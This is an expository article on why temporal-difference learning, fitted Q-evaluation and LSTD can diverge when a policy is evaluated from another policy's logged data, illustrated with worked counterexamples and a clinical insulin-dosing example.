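# Divergence of temporal-difference value learning when the logged data come from a different policy

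## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible. TD methods predict the long-run reward that follows from a situation, and they correct each prediction using a later prediction instead of waiting for the final outcome. Researchers often apply them to old records, such as hospital charts, to estimate how well a new way of making decisions would have done. In that use, repeated corrections sometimes make the predictions grow without limit, however many records there are.

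Medicine relies heavily on such estimates because ethical and practical barriers keep prospective trials scarce. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) call retrospective evaluation the de facto standard for judging clinical reinforcement learning. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies published since 2016. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulator and three ran a prospective trial on people.

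### A dosing rule judged from clinicians' records

One such system recommends an hourly insulin dose on the first day after heart surgery. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained it on the records of 5,228 patients and named it GLUCOSE. Its parts match those of a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions:

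- The state s describes the situation at a decision. Here it holds more than 70 measurements, among them recent glucose levels and whether the patient is on a ventilator.
- The action a is the dose, from 0 to 10 units an hour.
- The reward r is a number that scores the result. It is highest, at +0.2, for blood glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL, and drops to −1 below 70 or from 220 upwards. A further penalty of 0.001 times the squared dose discourages large corrections.
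- The next state s′ follows with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that depends only on the current state and action.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. GLUCOSE uses γ = 0.67, so a reward three hours away counts for 30% of an immediate one.

A policy π is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. Its value J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, when every action is chosen according to π. The evaluation policy (called the "target policy" in many papers) is the one whose value the researcher wants, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the data. Here GLUCOSE is the evaluation policy and the clinicians' policy is the behaviour policy.

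On 920 held-out patients, Desman and colleagues estimated a return of 0.0 for GLUCOSE and −1.29 for the clinicians. But the clinicians had given exactly the recommended dose only 27.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, the records contain only the consequences of a different dose, so the estimate depends on a fitted model to predict what the recommended dose would have done. The estimate is also biased in GLUCOSE's favor because the team trained 200 policies and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on these same patients. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the difference was smaller, with estimates of −0.63 for GLUCOSE and −1.02 for the clinicians.

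Averaging the recorded rewards would only estimate the value of the clinicians' policy. A researcher could instead keep only the patients whose whole treatment matched the new policy, or weight each patient's record by how likely it was under the new policy relative to the clinicians' policy. Such weighting is unbiased but makes poor use of the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a problem that has one state and two actions. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses by coin toss and the evaluation policy always takes the first action. After 24 decisions, only about one record in 16.8 million matches the evaluation policy throughout, yet a modest dataset is enough to estimate the reward for each action. Value functions can use that information because they work with single steps rather than whole histories.

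### The Q-function and the Bellman equation

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Averaging it over starting states, with first actions drawn from π, gives J(π). It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ Q^π(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the expected value, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the evaluation policy would choose there. Because a′ comes from the evaluation policy rather than the records, each record needs to supply only (s, a, r, s′), so data from another policy can be used.

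The Bellman operator T^π maps any function f of state-action pairs to the function r(s, a) + γ E[f(s′, a′)]. Q^π is its only fixed point, so estimating Q^π means looking for the function that T^π leaves unchanged.

### Three learners

The simplest estimates are linear. A vector of numerical features φ(s, a) represents each state-action pair, and the estimate is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·θ, with adjustable weights θ. Three methods of finding θ recur in the literature.

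**TD(0)** takes one record at a time, draws a′ from the evaluation policy and makes a small correction:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ φ(s′, a′)·θ − φ(s, a)·θ ] φ(s, a)

The bracketed term is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next pair, minus the estimate for the current pair. If it is positive, the current estimate was too low and the update raises it by an amount that the learning rate α controls. Using a current estimate in the training target is called bootstrapping.

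**Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE)** replaces the small corrections with a loop of complete regressions. It starts from some function f₀, usually zero. In round k it computes a target for every record from the previous fit, and then finds the function in a chosen class F that comes closest to those targets:

fₖ = the f in F that minimises the average of [ f(s, a) − r − γ fₖ₋₁(s′, π) ]²

The term fₖ₋₁(s′, π) is the previous fit averaged over the actions that the evaluation policy would take in s′. The targets change only between regression rounds. Several papers, including *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021), call this procedure fitted Q-iteration (FQI). Wang and colleagues treat it as the prototype of many practical algorithms. For example, a deep Q-network run on another policy's data with a slowly updated target network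 (a lagging copy that computes the targets) behaves like FQE with a neural network as the function class.

**Least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD)** has no rounds. It solves directly for the weights at which the average TD(0) correction is zero:

Aθ = b, where A = average of φ(s, a) [ φ(s, a) − γ φ(s′, π) ]ᵀ and b = average of r φ(s, a)

Here φ(s′, π) is the next state's feature vector, averaged over the evaluation policy's actions. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) show in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that linear TD and linear FQE are iterative methods for solving this same system. If the system has exactly one solution, they can converge only to that solution, but they may not converge at all.

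### Why a table converges

Suppose first that F places no restriction on the estimate, so that every state-action pair has its own adjustable entry. Take two states, 1 and 2, with two actions in each, "stay" and "move". Staying in state 2 pays 1 and everything else pays 0. The evaluation policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there, and γ is 0.9. FQE from a start of zero gives these estimates:

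| State and action | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 50 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 4.61 | 8.05 | 8.10 |
| 1, move | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 5.51 | 8.95 | 9.00 |
| 2, move | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 4.61 | 8.05 | 8.10 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.71 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10.00 |
| Largest error | 10.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 7.29 | 3.49 | 0.05 | |

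The largest error shrinks by a factor of 0.9 every round, and the general argument takes only a line. Apply T^π to two functions f and g and subtract. The rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the average of f − g over possible next pairs, and an average cannot exceed the largest value it averages:

max |T^π f − T^π g| ≤ γ max |f − g|

T^π leaves Q^π unchanged, so taking g = Q^π shows that each application of T^π multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Such an operator is called a contraction.

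This argument does not depend on the behaviour policy. The table has one entry per pair, and the regression sets each entry to the average target for that pair, however many records the other pairs have. If 97% of the data were "1, stay" and each other pair made up 1%, the table above would be identical. Where rewards or transitions are random, the averages for rare pairs are noisier, but more data reduces this noise.

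### Distribution shift and coverage

That lopsided dataset has complete coverage, since every pair appears in it. It also has severe distribution shift, because the pairs appear in very different proportions than they would under the evaluation policy. When the evaluation policy starts from state 1 and later visits are discounted, "1, move" accounts for 10% of the total weight and "2, stay" for 90%. The density ratio for "2, stay" is its share under the evaluation policy divided by its share in the data, which is 0.90/0.01 = 90.

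Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction with a navigation task. Good coverage requires example movements from many different locations, while low distribution shift requires a dataset that closely resembles the evaluation policy's own trips. Records from all over a building would meet the first requirement but could fail the second badly if the evaluation policy only walks from the entrance to one office. Old data is attractive because it is diverse, and a method that tolerates only mild shift gives up most of that diversity.

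Jiang and Xie measure the degree of coverage by the largest density ratio over all state-action pairs, which is 90 in the example and infinite if the data lack a pair that the evaluation policy uses. With linear estimates, it can be enough for the data to contain every direction in feature space that the evaluation policy visits, even if they miss some individual pairs.

### What the function class must contain

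A table cannot hold an entry for every combination of 70 clinical measurements, so practical estimates come from a restricted class of functions F, in which changing the estimate for one patient also changes it for others. In each FQE round, the Bellman operator produces a new function, which may lie outside F, and the regression replaces it with the nearest function in F. The distance between functions weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the data. The behaviour policy influences these frequencies, so it affects every round, although it was irrelevant when the estimates were stored in a table.

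The results below depend on two conditions on F. **Realizability** requires that F contain the true Q-function. For example, if each state-action pair in the two-state problem has a single feature equal to its true value (8.1, 9, 8.1 or 10, in the order of the table), then the class of all multiples of that feature is realizable, because the multiple θ = 1 gives the true Q-function.

**Bellman completeness** requires that T^π map every function in F to a function in F. If every action in every state gives a reward of 1, the constant functions form a complete class, since T^π maps the constant c to the constant 1 + γc. The one-feature class above is not complete, because T^π maps its zero function (θ = 0) to a function that is 1 for "2, stay" and 0 for the other three state-action pairs, which is not a multiple of the feature.

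In ordinary regression, realizability is enough: the function class only has to contain the right answer. FQE needs more because it solves a sequence of regressions, each with a different right answer, and only the last of these is Q^π. Completeness requires the class to contain all of them. According to *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), completeness roughly ensures that approximation errors do not multiply from stage to stage, and together with coverage it allows evaluation with a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states.

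Completeness is hard to satisfy. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can make completeness harder. If one non-constant function is added to a class of constant functions, for example, T^π must also map that new function to a member of the class. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) likewise calls completeness restrictive, but notes that realizability alone does not ensure convergence under distribution shift.

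### Divergence and its lookalikes

An estimate can be far from the truth without diverging. Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, call a learner stable if it reaches its fixed point from every starting value, and they measure the accuracy of the resulting estimate separately. The two-state problem shows why both checks are necessary. If the data contain no record of "2, stay" and its entry stays at zero, FQE immediately converges to a value of 0 for the evaluation policy's first move, whose true value is 9.

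Flawed data can have the same effect on a larger scale. Frost and colleagues took irregular records from simulated diabetes patients and averaged them into blocks of two or four hours, a common step in clinical studies. They then trained policies on the averaged data and evaluated them with FQE. The estimates were finite but 1.5 to 3 times too optimistic, because the averaging had produced sequences of events that never occurred and FQE estimated the policies' values from those sequences.

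Slow convergence is easy to mistake for either problem if training stops early. With a table, cutting the largest error a hundredfold takes at most 12 rounds at GLUCOSE's discount factor of 0.67, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. Distribution shift can slow convergence much further when the function class is restricted. On the lopsided dataset, FQE with the single feature converges to the right answer, but the same hundredfold reduction takes about 3,040 rounds at γ = 0.9, because 97% of the data pull each new fit towards the previous one.

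When FQE diverges, by contrast, further rounds take the estimate further from the true value. No true value in the two-state problem can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 10, but a diverging estimate eventually exceeds any bound. With the single feature above, FQE converges for any data that include "2, stay", even though the class is incomplete. Incompleteness therefore allows divergence but does not guarantee it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that FQE can diverge with a different one-feature class, which also contains the exact Q-function, even with infinite data and a perfect solution to every regression.

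## How a bootstrapped estimate can grow without limit

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, constructed an example of divergence with two states and one adjustable weight, which is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two states and one weight

Under the evaluation policy, state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. State 1 has the feature 1 and state 2 has the feature 2, so a weight w gives them the estimates w and 2w. The class is realizable because w = 0 gives the correct value for both states.

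Suppose that every usable record starts in state 1. This could happen if the behaviour policy always left state 2 by an action that the evaluation policy never takes, and if that action had a separate weight. Each record then shows a reward of 0 and a move to state 2, whose current estimate is 2w, so the FQE target is 2γw. Since the estimate for state 1 is the weight itself, the regression can match this target exactly:

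w ← 2γw

At γ = 0.9, the weight is multiplied by 1.8 each round. Starting from 1, it grows to 1.8, 3.24 and then 5.83, and passes 350 in the tenth round. Each regression fits its data perfectly, but the weight keeps growing because the estimate for state 2 is always twice the estimate for state 1, and no record in the data corrects it.

A TD(0) step on the same records has the same effect on a smaller scale. The target exceeds the estimate by 2γw − w, so the update is

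w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α of 0.1, each step multiplies the weight by 1.08, which doubles it about every nine steps. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 increases the doubling time to about 87 steps. For any γ above 0.5, a smaller learning rate slows the growth but cannot stop it.

With zero rewards, a weight initialized at exactly w = 0 would stay there, but only because 0 is already the correct weight. With rewards of −0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, the true values at γ = 0.9 are 1 and 2, so the correct weight is 1. Starting from the usual w = 0, FQE then produces weights of −0.8, −2.24 and −4.83. The error starts at 1 and again grows 1.8-fold each round.

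### The growth factor

Now return to zero rewards, and let a share p of the records start in state 1 and the rest in state 2. Both states lead to state 2, so both have the target 2γw. The regression chooses the new weight v that minimises

p (v − 2γw)² + (1 − p)(2v − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives p(v − 2γw) + 2(1 − p)(2v − 2γw) = 0, and therefore

v = γ (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) · w

Each round multiplies the weight by the growth factor γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.9, a starting weight of 1 develops as follows:

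| Share of records from state 1 | Growth factor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.24 | 357 | 5.8 trillion |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 | 46.9 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

Once the evaluation policy reaches state 2, it never leaves, so its long-run distribution has p = 0, where the growth factor is γ. If the policy starts in state 1 and later visits are discounted, state 1 gets 10% of the weight, and the estimate also converges.

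Raising the weight by 1 raises the estimate for state 1 by 1 but its target by 1.8, so records from state 1 push the weight up further. The same change raises the estimate for state 2 by 2 but its target by only 1.8, so records from state 2 pull the weight back down. At γ = 0.9, the estimate diverges when fewer than two thirds of the records come from state 2, because there are then too few to offset the push from state 1.

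TD(0) starts to diverge at the same point as FQE. Averaged over the data, its update multiplies the weight by 1 + α(4 − 3p)(g − 1), where g is the growth factor of FQE, so the weight grows whenever g exceeds 1. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) works through the same two states with 99% of the data from state 1 and γ = 0.99. The average TD correction is then about 0.97w before the learning rate is applied, and it points away from zero whether w is positive or negative. Kang calls w = 0 a repelling equilibrium because the weight stays there only if it starts there. LSTD solves for the equilibrium directly and would return w = 0 from the same data. The data are therefore sufficient to find the right answer, and the failure comes from how TD and FQE search for it.

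The Bellman operator maps the estimates (w, 2w) to (2γw, 2γw). Every function in the class gives state 2 twice the value of state 1, so this target lies outside the class unless w = 0, and the class is not Bellman complete. At each round, the regression replaces the target with a multiple of (1, 2), and the data determine which one. If all records come from state 1, the regression matches the target there and gives state 2 twice its target value. At γ = 0.9, the Bellman operator lowers the estimate for state 2 from 2w to 1.8w, and the regression then raises it to 3.6w.

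### Counterexamples from the 1990s

In their original version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave the two states equal weight, so p = 1/2 and the growth factor is 6γ/5. The estimate diverges from any non-zero start when γ exceeds 5/6. They compared this result with an earlier counterexample by Bertsekas, in which the weights converged to a poor estimate even though the function class contained a good one.

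Leemon Baird's counterexample of 1995 is larger and fails in a different way. In the standard textbook version there are seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The evaluation policy always takes the first action. The behaviour policy takes it one time in seven, which spreads the data evenly over the seven states. All rewards are 0 and γ is 0.99. There are eight weights, and the estimates are:

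- 2wᵢ + w₈ for each of the first six states, where wᵢ belongs to that state alone
- w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh state

Suppose that w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six estimates are then 3 each and the seventh is 12. The evaluation policy moves to the seventh state from everywhere, so every target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Six estimates are too low by 8.88 and one is too high by 0.12. TD(0) responds to the six large errors partly by raising the shared weight w₈, which counts double in the seventh state. The seventh estimate therefore rises when it should fall, and all seven targets rise with it. The weights diverge at any positive learning rate, even if each update averages over all the states instead of sampling one.

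Baird's example does not diverge under exact least-squares fitting. Its features can represent any set of values for the seven states, so the class is Bellman complete and each regression can match all its targets. FQE then behaves as it does in the tabular case, and the largest error shrinks by a factor of 0.99 each round. The Tsitsiklis and Van Roy example diverges even under exact least-squares fitting, because its single weight cannot match two equal targets.

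Both examples concern particular problems, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved more general results about linear TD in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. It converges with probability 1 if the records follow the evaluation policy's own trajectory, the features are linearly independent, and the learning rates decrease suitably. They also proved a converse, which the conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states most sharply. For any sampling distribution that differs from the policy's long-run distribution, there is a problem whose policy has that long-run distribution, and a set of linear features, for which TD(0) diverges. No mismatch, however small, is therefore safe for every problem, although a given problem may tolerate a large one.

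Their explanation treats the two steps of a round separately. The Bellman operator shrinks the differences between functions when those differences are weighted by how often the evaluation policy visits each state in the long run. Regression never enlarges differences weighted by how often each state appears in the data. If the two sets of frequencies match, the whole round is a contraction. Otherwise, regression can enlarge the differences that the Bellman operator has just reduced, as it did when it turned 1.8w into 3.6w for state 2.

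The guarantee for on-policy data holds only for linear estimates. The 1997 paper also gives an example in which TD diverges on the policy's own trajectory, with an estimate that is a smooth but nonlinear function of its weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy considered this function somewhat contrived and left open whether a neural network could fail in the same way.

### The deadly triad

Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. In the two-state example, removing any one of the three stops the growth. With γ again at 0.9 and the weight starting at 1, the initial estimates are 1 and 2.

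Without function approximation, each state has its own entry in a table. If the data include both states, both entries become 1.8 after one round and 1.62 after the next, and they keep shrinking towards 0. If the data include only state 1, the entry for state 2 stays at 2 and the entry for state 1 settles at 1.8. Those values are wrong, but they do not keep growing, because raising the entry for state 1 no longer raises the entry for state 2.

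Without bootstrapping, the target for each record is the total discounted reward that the evaluation policy would collect from then on. That total is 0 from either state, so a single regression gives w = 0 for every p. The targets do not depend on the weight, so an error cannot feed back into them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy likewise note that TD with full returns descends a fixed error function whatever the sampling distribution, and converges if the learning rates are suitable. With bootstrapping, the error function changes at every step, and convergence is no longer certain. However, when the data come from another policy, full returns require matching or weighting whole histories, which makes poor use of the records.

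With on-policy data, the growth factor is 0.90 for long-run proportions and 0.92 for discounted ones. A trajectory that enters state 2 stays there, so it also supplies the records that pull the weight back. But collecting such data means using the new policy, which a hospital wants to avoid before it has an estimate.

Some methods create the mismatch by using only part of the data. Kang describes one by Adusumilli and Eckardt, which economists can use to infer people's preferences from their recorded choices. It estimates what would follow if a person always took one reference action, using only the records in which people took that action. States generally occur in those records at different frequencies than they would if everyone always took the reference action, so the guarantee for on-policy data does not apply.

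The triad makes divergence possible but not certain. If 20% of the records come from state 1, all three ingredients are present, but the growth factor at γ = 0.9 is 0.95, so the estimate converges.

### Why more data and better fitting do not help

Neither a larger dataset with the same share p nor longer optimisation would prevent the divergence. The growth factor depends on γ and p but not on the number of records, and its derivation already assumes that every regression reaches its exact minimum. In the two-state example, more thorough fitting even speeds up the growth. When all records come from state 1, a complete regression multiplies the weight by 1.8, while one TD step at a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.08.

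Ordinary supervised learning minimises a single loss, so better optimisation helps. Jiang and Xie attribute the divergence of FQE partly to the lack of such a loss. FQE's loss changes every round, so minimising it in one round need not bring the estimate closer to the true value. When all records come from state 1, the regression error is zero at the end of every round, but the error in the estimated value grows without limit.

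Additional records can stop the divergence if they change the share that comes from each state. Suppose 900 of 1,000 records come from state 1, which gives a growth factor of 1.52 at γ = 0.9. Adding 9,000 records in the same proportions leaves the factor at 1.52. If all 9,000 come from state 2 instead, the share from state 1 falls to 9%, the growth factor drops to 0.92, and the estimate converges to the true value.

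## The conditions under which TD, FQE and LSTD succeed

Whether FQE converges depends on a single growth factor when there is one adjustable weight, and on the eigenvalues of the matrix that replaces this factor when there are several. TD and LSTD use the same averages of the data but succeed under different conditions, so one method can fail on a dataset from which another recovers the exact answer.

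### The iteration matrix of FQE

Two averages over the records determine how errors develop in linear FQE:

Σcov = average of φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ

Σcr = average of φ(s, a) φ(s′, a′)ᵀ

The feature covariance Σcov describes how large the features are in the data and which of them are large together. The cross-covariance Σcr relates the features of each recorded state-action pair to those of the next pair, where a′ comes from the evaluation policy. Let b be the average of r φ(s, a), as in LSTD. If Σcov is invertible, which means that no feature is redundant in the data, the least-squares fit in each round is

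θₖ₊₁ = Σcov⁻¹ (b + γ Σcr θₖ) = M θₖ + c, where M = γ Σcov⁻¹ Σcr and c = Σcov⁻¹ b

In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, where a share p of the records comes from state 1, Σcov is p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p and Σcr is 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p. The iteration matrix M is then the growth factor γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) from the previous section.

Starting from θ₀ = 0, the first fit is c, the second is c + Mc, and in general

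θₖ = (I + M + M² + … + Mᵏ⁻¹) c

If the class is realizable, the true weights θ* satisfy θ* = Mθ* + c, because the Bellman equation holds for every pair and therefore also on average. Subtracting this from the update gives the error:

θₖ − θ* = Mᵏ (θ₀ − θ*)

An eigenvector of M is a direction in which M only rescales the error, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. After k rounds, the error in that direction is λᵏ times its initial value. A negative λ makes the error change sign every round, and a complex pair makes it rotate between two directions, but whether it grows or shrinks in the long run depends only on |λ|. The largest |λ| is the spectral radius of M. Every error shrinks to zero if the spectral radius is below 1, but if it is above 1, any error with a component in the corresponding direction grows exponentially.

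Starting at the right answer does not help when the data are finite. Every round adds the same sampling error e, because the dataset does not change, and multiplies the error from earlier rounds by M. In the exact error formula that Wang and colleagues derived, sampling therefore contributes (I + M + … + Mᵏ⁻¹) e after k rounds. This sum converges if the spectral radius of M is below 1 and grows exponentially in the unstable directions if it is above 1.

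### How large the error gets when FQE is stable

In *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) call a problem stable if Σcov is invertible and the spectral radius of M is below 1. They prove that if the problem is stable and the class is realizable, FQE approaches the true Q-function as the numbers of records and rounds increase.

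A stable iteration can still amplify errors for a while. Suppose M has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), so both eigenvalues are 0.5. An error of 1 in the second weight causes an error of 10 in the first weight after one round. That error is still 10 after two rounds, 7.5 after three, and 0.2 after ten. The spectral radius does not measure this temporary growth, so an error bound needs a quantity that covers all rounds.

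Perdomo and colleagues take it from Lyapunov theory, which engineers use to analyse the stability of control systems. They first rescale the weights so that the length of an error vector equals the root-mean-square prediction error on the data. This turns M into γ Σcov^(−1/2) Σcr Σcov^(−1/2), written W here, which has the same eigenvalues. They then solve the equation X = WᵀXW + I, whose solution is

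X = I + WᵀW + (W²)ᵀW² + (W³)ᵀW³ + …

The sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius is below 1, and its norm ‖X‖ is large if errors grow before they shrink or if they shrink slowly. With n records, d features and T rounds, the average error of the estimated Q-function is, up to constants, at most

cond(X) ‖X‖² √(d log(1/δ)/n) + a term that shrinks exponentially with T

Here cond(X) is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of X. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ once n is large enough. The required n also depends on ‖X‖, because FQE uses an estimate of M, and a small sampling error can make that estimate unstable if M is only just stable.

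Older bounds use the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which can greatly overstate the difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a state that repeats with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to an absorbing state with no further reward. If the two states have features 1 and 0 and all records come from the repeating state, M is 0.7γ and ‖X‖ stays below 2 for every γ, whereas the effective horizon is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

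They also proved that stability is necessary. Even if FQE had the exact Σcov and Σcr, random errors in the rewards would make the variance of its weights grow exponentially when an eigenvalue has magnitude greater than 1. They established which problems FQE can solve, but not whether the error bound is as tight as possible.

### LSTD needs only an invertible system

LSTD solves Aθ = b with A = Σcov − γΣcr, which gives θ = (I − M)⁻¹c. When M is a single number, LSTD computes 1/(1 − M), while FQE adds up the series 1 + M + M² + …. The two agree only if |M| < 1. At M = 1.5 the series diverges, but LSTD still gives a finite solution because 1/(1 − M) = −2.

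Perdomo and colleagues proved that LSTD works on a realizable problem if Σcov and I − M are both invertible. I − M is invertible unless M has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, whereas stability requires every eigenvalue of M to be smaller than 1 in magnitude. LSTD can therefore solve every problem that FQE can, as well as some others.

Their example of the difference is the same two-state problem, but with every reward +1 or −1 at equal probability, so both true values are still 0. If 90% of the records come from state 1 and γ = 0.9, M is about 1.52. With 7,700 records, the average rewards typically differ from zero by enough to give a first fit of about 0.01. Fitting repeatedly then has this effect:

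| Method | Estimated weight (true weight 0) |
|---|---|
| FQE, round 1 | 0.01 |
| FQE, round 21 | 131 |
| LSTD | −0.019 |

No policy in this problem can have a value above 10. A hundred times as many records would shrink the first error to about 0.001, but five or six rounds of FQE would cancel that reduction. LSTD's error would shrink tenfold and not grow back. Perdomo and colleagues point out that FQE fails here because the next state has the larger feature. If state 2's feature were smaller than 1, FQE would converge at any p.

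LSTD becomes unreliable when A is nearly singular. Its error bound is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of I − W. Perdomo and colleagues write that the two-state problem is invertible for every p and γ between 0 and 1, but it is not invertible when the growth factor is exactly 1. At γ = 0.9 with a third of the records from state 1, Σcov and γΣcr are both 3, so A is zero. With 34% from state 1, A is −0.008. An error of 0.013 in b shifted the weight by 0.019 in the table, but would shift it by 1.6 here.

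Since LSTD needs only realizability and a linear class, Jiang and Xie interpret the smallest singular value of A as LSTD's measure of coverage. They caution that this value has little intuitive meaning unless the data are on-policy. A researcher can compute it from the records but cannot easily tell from it which patients or actions are missing.

Realizability rarely holds exactly. When even the best weights miss the true Q-function by up to ε, Perdomo and colleagues bound the additional error by roughly ε(1 + ℓ²/σ). The leverage ℓ is the largest length of a feature vector after rescaling by Σcov^(−1/2), so it is large when the data rarely contain some feature direction. Collecting more data does not remove this error, but it stays proportional to ε as long as A is not close to singular.

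### Where every linear estimator fails

When I − M is not invertible, switching algorithms helps only if the new one uses more information from the data. FQE and LSTD depend on the data only through Σcov, Σcr and b. Perdomo and colleagues call such methods linear estimators and prove that none of them can solve a problem where I − M is not invertible, even with infinite data.

The two-state problem with p = 1/3 and γ = 0.9 shows why. If the rewards are zero, both true values are 0, but if the rewards are −0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, the true values are 1 and 2. The two versions have the same features and transitions, and therefore the same Σcov and Σcr. The average b is also the same, because (1/3)(1)(−0.8) + (2/3)(2)(0.2) = 0. A linear estimator must therefore give the same answer to both, so it is wrong for at least one.

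The same construction works whenever I − M is singular, because there is then a non-zero vector v with Σcov v = γΣcr v. Adding φ(s, a)·v − γ E[φ(s′, a′)·v] to the reward of every state-action pair adds φ(s, a)·v to the Q-function, which therefore remains linear in the features. The new reward changes b by Σcov v − γΣcr v, which is zero.

A method that uses each state's rewards separately would immediately distinguish the two problems. Perdomo and colleagues also mention BVFT, an algorithm by Xie and Jiang that can succeed in some problems without invertibility. But it needs strong coverage of all states and actions and has no efficient implementation.

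In other cases the data lack the information needed to determine the values. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, which repeats forever and gives an unknown reward at each step. The single feature is γ in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and all the data come from state 1, where the reward is zero. Any weight θ then fits the data perfectly, because the estimate and the target for state 1 are both γθ. No algorithm can recover the true weight, because it depends on the reward in state 2, which the data don't include.

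### One linear system, three preconditioners

Wu and colleagues show that FQE can fail to converge where TD converges, although a common view of the two methods suggests otherwise. In this view, TD takes one step towards each fixed set of targets, whereas FQE takes enough steps to fit them completely. Partially fitted FQE lies in between, taking t steps before the targets change.

In their account, all three methods solve Aθ = b by repeating the update

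θ ← θ + C (b − Aθ)

The bracket measures how far the current weights are from solving the system, and the matrix C, called a preconditioner, converts that gap into a change in the weights. The methods differ only in C, which determines whether the updates reach the solution. If A is invertible, the conditions are as follows:

| Method | Preconditioner C | Condition for success from every start |
|---|---|---|
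| TD, averaged over the data | αI | Every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, and α is small enough |
| Partially fitted FQE | α[I + (I − αΣcov) + … + (I − αΣcov)ᵗ⁻¹] | The spectral radius of I − CA is below 1 |
| FQE | Σcov⁻¹ | The spectral radius of M is below 1 |
| LSTD | None; it solves the system directly | A is invertible |

At t = 1 the partially fitted preconditioner is αI. As t increases, it approaches Σcov⁻¹, provided α is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Σcov. For TD, "small enough" means α is below the smallest value of 2 Re(λ)/|λ|² over the eigenvalues λ of A. TD(0) on single records also needs decreasing learning rates.

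TD can converge where FQE diverges, even with a single weight. Suppose the feature of state 2 is −2 instead of 2, all rewards stay at zero, and every record comes from state 1. At γ = 0.9 the FQE target is −1.8w, so a weight of 1 becomes −1.8 and then 3.24. Each fit moves the weight toward zero, the correct value, but overshoots it. Each TD update multiplies the weight by 1 − 2.8α, so TD converges at any positive learning rate α below 0.71.

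Wu and colleagues give a less obvious example with three state-action pairs, two linearly independent features and γ = 0.8. The feature vectors are (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), and the pairs make up 70%, 10% and 20% of the data. The eigenvalues of A are 0.094 and 0.010, so TD converges at any learning rate below about 21. M has an eigenvalue of −1.011, so one component of FQE's error changes sign every round and doubles in size about every 63 rounds. Moving only 99% of the way to each new fit would reduce the overshoot enough for the iteration to converge.

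In their example of the reverse, FQE converges and TD diverges. The three state-action pairs have feature vectors (0.1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.7, 1.0) and make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data. The evaluation policy moves to the third pair at least 60% of the time. FQE converges because the spectral radius of M is 0.946, which is below 1. The eigenvalues of A are −0.00056 ± 0.0248i, and because their real part is negative, TD spirals outwards at every learning rate. The error takes about 800 steps to double at a learning rate of 1 and about 11,700 at 0.1, so the divergence could easily go unnoticed in a short training run.

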